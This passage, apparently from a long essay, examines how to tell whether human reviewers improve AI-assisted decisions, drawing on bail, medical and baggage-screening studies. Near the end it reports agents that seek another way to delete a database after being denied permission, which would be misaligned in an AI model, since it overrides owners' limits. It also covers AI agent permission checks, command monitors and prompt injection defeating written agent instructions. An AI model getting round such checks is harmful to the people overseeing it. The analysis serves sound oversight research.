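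Protecting reviewers for single decisions shouldn't prevent an employer from acting on a pattern of bad ones. Most of the bail judges described earlier made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm, and somebody should have been able to tell them so. People who know the work should look for such patterns in agreements as well as overrides. The first response should usually be training. If a reviewer keeps making the same mistakes, the employer may have to restrict her work or remove her from it, as the FAA can with a pilot who isn't competent.

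Override data also need limits on their use. An employer could promise that no manager will see individual override rates, that pay and promotion won't depend on them, and that the rates alone will never justify discipline. A target for how often reviewers agree with the AI would break this promise. The limits can't extend to the record of a particular decision, because the affected person may need it to appeal or sue. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes a similar distinction. It keeps many safety analyses confidential if hospitals share them with approved safety organisations, but it doesn't cover the patient's own medical record. A deployer could likewise keep the reason for each override in the affected person's file and restrict access to the statistics about staff.

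Finally, a reviewer needs to be able to take a disagreement to someone other than her line manager, who may have chosen the software or have a target that depends on staff following it. An outside body such as a labour agency or an arbitrator can reverse an unfair dismissal, but that can take months, and a nurse with a sepsis patient needs an answer within minutes. Hart got one because a doctor happened to be nearby. A hospital could name a senior clinician for each shift to settle such disagreements immediately, and could record that the nurse asked.

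## How can one tell whether a reviewer improves decisions or only takes the blame?

A reviewer improves decisions if more of them are right after her review than before it. To find out, a deployer has to compare her decisions with the AI's recommendations and with the right answers, which are often hard to get. Whether she only takes the blame is a separate question that depends on what she could have known and done. The same reviewer can correct some kinds of error and only take the blame for others.

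### Why the override rate is not enough

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 900 are right. Reviewer A corrects 40 of the errors but also overrides 36 correct recommendations. Her override rate is 7.6 percent, and 904 of the final decisions are right, a gain of 4. Reviewer B corrects 10 errors and overrides no correct recommendations. Her override rate is 1 percent, and 910 of the final decisions are right, a gain of 10. A manager who looked only at override rates might conclude that B was rubber-stamping, although she improved the decisions more than A did.

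Let *V* be the number of overrides and *g* the share of them that are right. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, and overriding a right one always gives the wrong answer. The number of right decisions therefore changes by

*gV* − (1 − *g*)*V* = (2*g* − 1)*V*

which is positive only when *g* is greater than one half. If both kinds of error do equal harm, review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. A barely passes, with 40 of 76, or 53 percent. When there are more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, so the deployer should compare corrections with spoiled answers directly.

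A reviewer can pass this test and still be a poor safeguard. All of B's overrides are right, but she misses 90 of the 100 errors. The radiologists in the study of 32,000 scans also passed easily, but nobody knows how many errors they missed.

The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. If accepting a wrong recommendation is four times as harmful as overturning a right one, only a fifth of overrides need to be right to break even, by the same arithmetic as in the debt example. The ranking of the two reviewers also changes. If each spoiled answer counts as 1 and each corrected error as 4, A's review is worth 160 − 36 = 124 and B's is worth 40. A ranks higher whenever a missed error is more than 1.2 times as harmful as a spoiled answer, so a deployer should decide how harmful each kind of error is before comparing reviewers.

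### Ability and readiness to reject

B may be better than A at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or she may only want more proof before she rejects anything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that wrong recommendations tend to look more suspicious to a reviewer than right ones, though the two groups overlap, and that she rejects everything above some threshold of suspicion. Her ability is how far apart the two groups look to her, and her readiness to reject depends on where she sets the threshold.

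The usual measure of ability is

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-override rate)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50 percent gives 0, for example, and a share of 84 percent gives about 1. Reviewer A catches 40 percent of errors (*z* = −0.25) and wrongly overrides 4 percent of right answers (*z* = −1.75), so her *d′* is 1.5. Someone who rejects recommendations at random has a *d′* of 0, because she rejects right and wrong ones equally often.

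The table shows what a reviewer with A's ability would achieve in the same 1,000 cases if she were either more or less willing to reject.

| Readiness to reject | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 20 | 9 | +11 |
| Reviewer A's | 76 | 40 | 36 | +4 |
| High | 213 | 69 | 144 | −75 |

A could therefore overtake B just by rejecting less. If A were so cautious that she caught only 10 errors, she would typically spoil two or three right answers, and about one time in twelve she would, by luck, spoil none. So the fact that B spoiled none is only weak evidence that B is more able. The calculation assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real cases.

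A reviewer who has trouble telling good recommendations from bad ones needs better evidence or training, while one who overrides the AI too readily or too rarely needs to know how often it is wrong and how much harm each error does.

Pressure can change how readily reviewers follow a recommendation without making them better at judging cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or committed new offences changed little.

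The tennis officials who shifted their calls under Hawk-Eye are a similar case. Almog and colleagues estimate that the officials' error rate on balls within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If both kinds of wrong call are equally harmful, the shift justified spending about 32 percent more on Hawk-Eye than a calculation that ignored the shift would have. But if a wrong "in" call that nobody corrects is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, the shift made Hawk-Eye worth less.

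### Comparing the AI, the person and both

The most direct test compares decisions on three groups of similar cases: one decided by the AI alone, one by a person alone, and one by a person who sees the AI's recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result "weak synergy" when the combination beats the person alone, and "strong synergy" when it also beats the AI alone. A hospital needs weak synergy to justify buying the AI, but to justify keeping the reviewer on grounds of accuracy, it needs to know whether the reviewer and the AI together beat the AI alone.

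Letting the AI decide real cases by itself may be illegal or dangerous. A deployer can instead test the AI on closed cases whose right answers are already known, or record what it would have decided on real cases while people continue to make the decisions. Reviewers may take more or less care with closed cases, because nobody's benefit depends on the result.

Experiments may also underestimate people by never telling them how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that the lack of feedback partly explains the poor results for human-AI teams in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Feedback after each case can help people learn how accurate they and the AI are, so these experiments may not predict what trained reviewers could do. But they may be realistic for the many real reviewers who get no feedback either.

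Testing an AI alone can't show how much work its reviewers will have. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI systems audit patient records, then looked for the policy that would meet an accuracy target with the least review by clinicians. Two systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To qualify at a target of 76 percent, the first needed human review of 39.2 percent of its cases and the second 29.6 percent. A hospital that chose the first system for its slightly higher score would need 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases.

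### Showing the recommendation at random

A deployer can run a stronger test without letting the AI decide anything. The software calculates a recommendation for every case but shows it to the reviewer in only half of them, chosen at random. Random assignment makes the two halves similar, so a large difference in the quality of decisions must come from showing the recommendation. The affected person shouldn't know which half she is in, because knowing might change how she behaves.

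This design measures how much the AI helps the reviewer. A deployer that suspects the reviewer is only there to sign needs to know how much she improves on the AI's recommendations, which the design doesn't measure directly.

Reviewers also change as they use a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. Suppose reviewers who have never used the AI get 15 percent of cases wrong. On their first day with it they get 10 percent wrong, and after three months 14 percent. If the deployer then takes it away, they get 18 percent wrong, because they have lost practice. Wang and Baiocchi would measure four effects here:

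- The immediate effect is an improvement of 5 points.
- The habituation effect, from repeated use, is a deterioration of 4 points.
- The global effect combines these, leaving an improvement of 1 point.
- The skilling effect, which appears when the AI is gone, is a deterioration of 3 points.

A one-week trial would capture most of the improvement but miss the later decline. A trial that turned the AI on and off from case to case would also give biased results, because reviewers would carry habits formed with the AI into the cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi show that this bias arises whether reviewers grow too trusting, tire of alerts or gradually learn when to rely on the system.

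They propose randomising reviewers instead. Some always have the AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. This can separate all four effects, but the estimates are less precise, and the AI must stay the same throughout. A benefits office with five reviewers could hardly use this design.

### A second reader who doesn't know the first answer

A small office can use blind second review, in which a colleague decides a sample of finished cases without seeing the recommendation, the first decision or the outcome. As with the sampled rechecks described earlier, the sample should include both agreements and overrides, mixed so that the colleague can't tell them apart. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person can settle the case.

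Suppose the second reader checks all 76 of A's overrides and 154 of the 924 recommendations she accepted. He finds that 40 of the overrides were right and 10 of the accepted recommendations he checked were wrong. Since he checked one in six of the accepted recommendations, A probably missed about 60 errors in all. She therefore caught 40 of about 100 errors, a catch rate of 40 percent. Because this estimate is based on only 10 missed errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 27 to 58 percent. Checking more accepted recommendations would narrow that range.

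The second reader can make the same mistake as the first, especially if both had the same training. He also can't find evidence that was never in the file. If neither reader knows that the claimant's employer reported the wrong income, both will accept the error and the audit will count the decision as correct. Some of the sampled cases should therefore get a fuller investigation, including a call to the affected person.

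### Seeded errors, as in airport screening

Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags. The system, called threat image projection, records whether the screener noticed the object and then tells her it was a test. Real bombs are so rare that an airport can't measure how well its screeners find them by waiting for one. The inserted images also give screeners practice and feedback that the job wouldn't otherwise provide.

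One early use closely resembled the review of AI recommendations. The CTX 5000 scanner detected explosives automatically, and its operators had to work out which of its alarms were false. Maguire and Dunn wrote the US aviation regulator a plan for testing whether inserting threats into the scanner's images would improve the operators' performance and keep it from declining.

Inserted images can also show when performance declines. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that EU rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over longer sessions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of inserted images in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. A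 deployer could use seeded errors in the same way to find out how long its reviewers can work before they need a break.

To seed errors in a benefits office, the deployer would take closed cases with well-established answers, change the names and dates, and attach wrong recommendations of the kinds its AI makes. It would put these cases in the ordinary queue, record what the reviewer did, and then immediately tell her the right answer. It must also include some disguised cases with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The software must stop any test decision from reaching a real claimant.

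Small numbers are again a problem. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. If she catches 120 of 200, the range is 53 to 67 percent. At one seeded error in every 100 files, a reviewer who handles 100 files a day would need 200 working days to see 200 of them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results until there are enough to analyse, using a large and representative library of threats, and allowing for how difficult each image is. An office that can't collect enough results for each reviewer can still estimate the catch rate of a whole team.

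A seeded test covers only errors that somebody has thought of. An office that plants wrong dates will learn how well its staff catch wrong dates, but not whether they would catch a new fault in the AI. Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. Frequent tests keep people alert, so a catch rate measured with one seeded error in ten files may not hold if the office later stops the tests and real errors are rare.

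### Outcomes that nobody will ever see

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. In tennis, by contrast, the Hawk-Eye camera system records where the ball landed regardless of the official's call.

Suppose an AI recommends refusing 100 loan applicants. A reviewer overrides it for 20 of them, and 15 repay, so three quarters of these overrides were right. But nobody knows how many of the other 80 would have repaid. She caught all of the AI's errors if none of them would have, but only 15 out of 95, or 16 percent, if all of them would have. When she refuses someone whom the AI recommended accepting, the lender can't tell whether the override was right, so it can't apply the more-than-half rule without further evidence.

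A lender can get some of that evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. The lender loses money when those loans go bad, and in criminal justice the same approach could lead to someone becoming the victim of a crime. Missing outcomes are less of a problem when the right answer is already in a document. For example, an auditor can check whether a claim was filed too late without waiting to see what the claimant does.

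Visible outcomes can also mislead. In a randomised trial in Utah, judges made bail decisions with or without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk score for defendants. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the defendants whose judges had not seen the score. Among those for whom the PSA favoured release without cash bail, 9.8 percent faced new charges or arrest within two years when the judge made the same choice, compared with 14.0 percent when the judge demanded cash bail. The judges may have noticed real signs of danger, or the bail itself may have led people to lose their jobs and made new charges or arrest more likely.

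To judge a decision, one needs to know what would have happened under the alternative. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types: those who would stay out of trouble whatever the judge did, those who would offend either way, those whom cash bail would stop from offending, and those whom it would provoke into offending. A score that predicts only what people do after release can't distinguish a defendant whom bail would stop from one who would offend anyway.

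### What the bail studies found

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city. In the study, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain one.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* separates ability from leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 18 percent of those she releases miss court or get arrested again. The researchers estimate what that figure would be if the algorithm had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If the estimate is 15 percent, her choices made the results 3 percentage points worse. A judge who was more lenient but ranked defendants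 as the algorithm did would show no difference.

Some of the people whom the algorithm would release were in jail, so the researchers estimated their outcomes from other judges' cases. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The outcomes of those judges' defendants show roughly what the people detained by stricter judges would have done. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges. If they had considered only the best and worst possible behaviour of the detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

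On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The good judges had similar politics to the others and about as much experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight than the weaker judges on mental health, drug use and money, and less on demographic factors such as race. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which individual judges were good, so an employer with a few dozen overrides per reviewer should be very cautious about ranking its staff.

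A study of New York City judges reached a milder conclusion. Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This figure is a share of judges, so it doesn't support the article's claim that algorithms would be 20 percent more accurate.

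Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 arrests from a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The results favoured the judges over the PSA. Judges saw the score in a random half of the cases. When they did not see it, their decisions differed from its recommendation about 30 percent of the time, mostly because they were more lenient. Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change how often the judges were wrong.

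Randomisation let the researchers measure this change despite the missing outcomes. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. Judges who don't see the score release 600 people who stay out of trouble, and judges who do see it release 605. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 would have stayed out of trouble if released, but random assignment makes that number, *N*, about the same in both halves. The judges demand unnecessary bail from *N* − 600 people without the score and *N* − 605 with it. *N* cancels out when we compare the two, so about 5 fewer people face unnecessary bail because judges see the score.

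The same method doesn't work for the PSA alone, because it never decided a defendant's case by itself. The researchers could calculate only a range for how it would have done. That range still showed that the PSA would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. If one unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new offence, the judges did better than the PSA. At lower ratios, the researchers couldn't tell which was better. In a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that for violent offences the judges did better at ratios of 0.35 and above. They also tested an AI system based on Llama 3, an old language model, and found that it too was harsher than the judges.

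The two studies made different comparisons, so they may not actually disagree about whether judges beat algorithms. The study of 62 judges held the release rate equal, so it tested who was better at ranking defendants by risk. The Wisconsin study compared judges with the PSA at its actual threshold, which was harsh. A county might have improved the PSA a good deal by changing that threshold. Neither study shows whether judges are better or worse than algorithms in general.

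Judges who use the same score can also differ widely. In Utah, judges were harsher than the PSA. In 52.7 percent of all cases decided without the score, they demanded cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. When they saw the score, the share was 46.1 percent. They decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. A county that inferred from the Wisconsin results that human review would make decisions more lenient could have been badly wrong.

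The final report on the Wisconsin trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found no effect on outcomes. Court officials who saw the score moved somewhat towards its recommendations. But 28 percent of defendants in the group with the score committed new offences, compared with 27 percent in the group without it, and the time people spent in jail didn't change either. The researchers suspect that the score was poor at sorting people by risk. They also estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. If that estimate is right, even a perfect reviewer could hardly have reduced crime, so a deployer could not have judged her skill from crime rates.

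In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Auditing for a liability sponge

These tests don't show whether it is fair to blame a reviewer for a particular error. To check whether reviewers are a liability sponge, or what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a deployer can sample decisions that turned out wrong and answer four questions about each.

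| Question | Where to look | Sign of a liability sponge |
|---|---|---|
| Could she have known? | The file and screen as they were when she decided | The proof was in a database she couldn't open |
| Did she have time? | Her workload that day, and how long colleagues need to find similar errors | She had four minutes for a ten-minute check |
| Could she change the result? | Earlier overrides, traced to the final decision | A manager or the software restored the recommendation |
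| Could she do so without penalty? | Pay, appraisals and shifts after overrides and after acceptances | Colleagues who overrode correctly lost a bonus |

The reviewer had a fair chance to prevent the error only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If each condition holds in 80 percent of cases, independently of the others, all four hold in only 41 percent. An employer that checks its policies separately and finds that each mostly works could still be blaming people for errors they usually had no fair chance to prevent.

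Hindsight makes the first question hard, because an error looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out. The auditor can mix the same file with ordinary ones and give them to competent colleagues who don't know what happened, with the same screen and time limit. If 2 out of 20 catch the error, it makes little sense to call the reviewer careless for missing it, but if 18 do, she should explain why she missed it. Results from seeded errors of the same type can serve the same purpose.

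The auditor should then compare these answers with the office's records of who was blamed. Suppose an office made 50 wrong decisions and the reviewers had a fair chance to prevent 10 of them. If the office recorded 40 as reviewer error, at least 30 of those records are unfair. Someone other than the reviewers' managers should do the counting, since the managers set the quotas.

A reviewer can raise accuracy and still fail this audit. She may reliably correct wrong dates but also take the blame for biased scores that she can't detect from a single file. The audit should therefore report each type of error separately. A reviewer with the file, plenty of time and full authority isn't a liability sponge, but she may still spoil more decisions than she corrects.

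### What accuracy leaves out

A reviewer who doesn't make decisions more accurate may still be worthwhile, for example by giving honest reasons or listening to the side of the person affected. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds that a judge can consider morally relevant facts that were not available when developers trained the algorithm.

A hearing lets people supply such facts, although Iakovlev and Liang's model suggests that this will often do little for accuracy. The model leaves out any value people place on an empathetic listener. If the model is roughly right, the case for a hearing will often have to rest on fairness to the person, which accuracy figures don't measure.

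These benefits need evidence too, or a deployer could cite them to defend any useless reviewer. An auditor can read a sample of refusal letters and check whether each gives the fact that decided the case and what the person could do about it. She can ask claimants whether they understood the reason and had a chance to answer it. She should also check that the stated reason was the real one.

The auditor can compare what the decision-maker intended before a hearing with what she decided after it. The 62 judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing began. The defendant appeared by video from jail for less than five minutes and the judge typically asked no questions, so the hearing gave the defendant little chance to change the judge's mind.

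## When is case-by-case human review the wrong safeguard?

Case-by-case review is the wrong safeguard if the reviewer makes a system's decisions worse, or if cases arrive faster than she can consider them. Requiring it anyway can lead managers, courts and the public to accept a poor system because they assume somebody is checking it. Other safeguards can do some of a reviewer's work, but each has its own gaps.

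### Green's argument against mandatory oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court cases. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Officials with real discretion often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. Policies on meaningful involvement require reviewers who can override the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it. But Green finds little evidence that authority or explanations improve decisions, or that training stops reviewers from depending on the algorithm. Police in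 London, for example, were free to reject a facial recognition system's matches, but judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

Agencies often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green points out that checking the predictions can be harder than the job the staff had before.

His other objection is that oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain.

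Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they chose to put such a system into use.

This objection would apply even to a perfect reviewer. If a city shouldn't scan faces in public at all, a reviewer who removes every false match only makes the practice harder to oppose.

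Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. He would ban some uses, such as predictive policing. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual judgment.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
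|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people to oversee the algorithm would first have to show that they can do so. It would start with quick laboratory experiments on lay people, repeat them with the staff who would do the job, and keep monitoring after the launch. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Under a similar rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's consent to use surveillance technology.

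### Is the premise still right?

Green wrote that the vast majority of research shows people can't oversee algorithms reliably. Some later experiments support him. In one, physicians classifying heart sounds kept accepting an AI's answers after it had broken down completely. Asking them to decide before seeing the AI's answers, a remedy Green considered promising, didn't help.

Other results show that Green's premise is too broad. Northwell's radiologists corrected far more errors by their software than they introduced themselves. The law students in the Los Angeles experiment caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes, and judges in Wisconsin imposed less unnecessary cash bail than they would have by following a risk score. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many erroneous scores.

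The evidence now supports a weaker premise, that nobody can assume a particular group of reviewers will help. This is enough to justify Green's proposal, because it requires a test without presupposing that everyone will fail. It is also reasonable to make the agency pay for the test, since it chose the system and has the data.

### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Suppose an AI gets 97 of every 100 cases right, but only 95 are right after human review. The review then leaves two more people in every 100 with a wrong decision. Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argued in a JAMA essay that physicians may soon make an AI's care worse. According to Medical Economics, they predict that AI could be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They cite a trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best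 dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

The essay also compares medicine with chess. An unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers. But chess suits the argument unusually well because the board shows everything that matters, the rules stay the same, and players learn the result within hours. In a benefits office, files can omit important facts, rules change, and staff may never learn that a refusal was wrong. A deployer that removes its reviewers would therefore have to keep checking that the AI is still better than they were.

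The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians say that AI should support doctors, not replace them. One argument for their position is that average accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 10,000 AI prescriptions, needlessly changes 100 with little harm, and stops two fatal overdoses. Her review lowers accuracy by about one percentage point but leaves patients much better off. However, people tend to miss rare errors. A fixed dose limit might stop both overdoses, and she could then review only the prescriptions that exceed it.

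A reviewer may also know something the AI doesn't, for example that a patient has stopped eating. Often it would be better for her to record this before the AI makes its recommendation, so that the recommendation can take it into account and she doesn't need a veto. Green similarly argues that an agency should change an algorithm that ignores a relevant factor, or stop using it. But if nobody can list the relevant facts in advance, the decision needs discretion, and a person should make it.

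Legitimacy is a stronger argument for human review in some settings than in others. A patient can agree to treatment by a more accurate machine, but someone accused of benefit fraud can't choose a different government, and can reasonably expect a person to hear her side before the state takes her money. That is a good reason to hold a hearing, but a weak reason to employ someone to glance at every file without speaking to the claimant.

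Finally, doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whom Gaube and colleagues cite, studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 percent in examinations done without AI. Something else may also have changed, such as the patients or the workload. But if AI caused the decline, comparisons between doctors and AI will increasingly favour the AI, partly because the doctors are getting worse. Eventually, nobody may be able to take over when the AI fails.

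Reviewing AI recommendations may not maintain these skills, since the reviewer sees an answer each time. A hospital could instead reserve some cases for doctors to decide unaided. If the AI is right in 95 percent of cases and doctors in 90 percent, reserving 500 cases out of 10,000 would cause about 25 extra errors. Doctors could avoid these errors by practicing on closed cases instead, as pilots practice in flight simulators.

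### When AI agents ask for approval

An AI agent that writes software may run hundreds of commands in a session, and many agents ask the user's permission for each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 percent of these requests. Because most commands are harmless, that rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't reviewing them carefully. But 62 percent of users had at some point turned the permission checks off or told the software to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

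Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command never ran, even if a tester approved it. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not for what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the command, while an AI checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

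The checker alone caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Adding the testers would have raised that to only 89.6 percent, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands the checker missed.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was explaining why it had made the checker the default. The testers had no code of their own to protect and may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the checker blocked safe commands in this experiment, which matters because a checker that blocked every command would catch 100 percent of the unsafe ones.

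The company found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the checker. But an AI model graded the harm, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

People review better when they expect danger. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught two thirds of the threats, but only 20.8 percent of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The players knew it was a test, and about 34 percent of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary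 work. The game and Anthropic's experiment used different people and commands, so the gap between their catch rates isn't an exact measure of how much expectation matters.

*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in April 2026, warns that approval becomes a reflex when people are asked for it constantly, "shifting liability to humans who have been placed in a position to fail". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, as saying in an interview that people who review agents' actions start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

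Amazon sells alternatives to constant human approval, but it still uses and recommends human review for some decisions. AWS wants a person to decide when an agent proposes to move money or change valuable data. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents connected with AI-assisted changes to its software. The company's public-sector arm also defends human review of food-assistance claims, where a wrong decision can deprive a family of its benefits (AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*).

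Anthropic's figures suggest asking people fewer, larger questions, such as whether to approve a whole plan instead of each command. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans its coding agent presented for approval. Someone who reviews 200 commands for three seconds each spends ten minutes and probably learns little. That would be enough time to read a plan properly. But the agent may later depart from the plan, so the user still needs some protection while it works.

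### Three layers of oversight

Case-by-case review is part of what Gaube and colleagues call the real-time layer, in which people correct or stop individual outputs before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, people study results in aggregate and change the AI, the task or the organisation. The compliance layer covers the enforcement of laws and contracts.

A hospital radiologist corrects and records an AI error in one patient's report. A safety officer notices that such errors are becoming more common in a certain group of patients, and a committee stops the hospital from using the AI for that group. A compliance officer can require the hospital to have the model retrained. If the radiologist's corrections never reach the safety officer, the hospital may miss the pattern.

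Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting agents, which may need guardrails in place before deployment. They tried a planning template based on their framework in four fields, including hiring and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring example, the template exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other. The template evidently helps people find gaps in a plan, but nobody has yet shown that organisations using it make fewer errors.

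Systemic oversight comes too late for the first people a fault harms. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases a month and its error rate rises from 5 to 8 percent. If its managers look at the results monthly, about 300 more people will have received wrong decisions before anyone notices. The deployer needs a way to find and reopen those cases as well as fix the system.

### Audits, limits and reversible decisions

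A sampled audit is one way to supply the systemic layer with evidence. If a fault affects a share *r* of decisions and the auditors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they see no example of it is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

An audit of 300 decisions has about a 5 percent chance of missing a fault that affects one decision in 100, but a 74 percent chance of missing one that affects one in 1,000. Audits are therefore a good way to find common errors, but a rare and catastrophic error calls for a barrier that prevents it.

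AWS recommends building such barriers outside the agent, in software that controls which tools, operations and data it can use. Written instructions to the agent aren't enough, because malicious text in a web page or document can make it ignore them. According to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), Amazon announced a service in December 2026 that uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within its owner's rules. Unlike ordinary tests, which cover only the situations somebody tried, a proof can cover every situation the rules describe.

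A proof can't show that the rules are the right ones. A customer-service agent that may refund up to £500 at a time can still pay out £499 a hundred times unless somebody also limited the total. Brandwine describes agents that fixate on deleting a database they were supposed to upgrade, and that look for another way to delete it if they learn they lack permission. A good limit should therefore prevent the harmful result, such as the loss of data, and not just block one command that causes it. Limits also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls a closed environment for agents safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

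People can correct a reversible decision after it takes effect. An agent could move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. A benefits office could keep paying a claimant while it investigates a fraud flag. But correcting a decision later works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Repayment also may not undo all the harm, since a refund of seized wages doesn't return a home the claimant lost in the meantime.

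AWS suggests relaxing human control in stages. The organisation starts by requiring approval before the agent acts, and records what the agent recommended, what the reviewer decided and what happened. If the record is good, it moves that type of operation to review after the fact, and perhaps later to full autonomy. It restores approvals if performance declines, and keeps some limits permanently. Outcomes are the essential part of this record because a reviewer who approves everything by reflex will always agree with the agent, and that agreement could be mistaken for proof that review is no longer needed.

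### AI systems that check other AI systems

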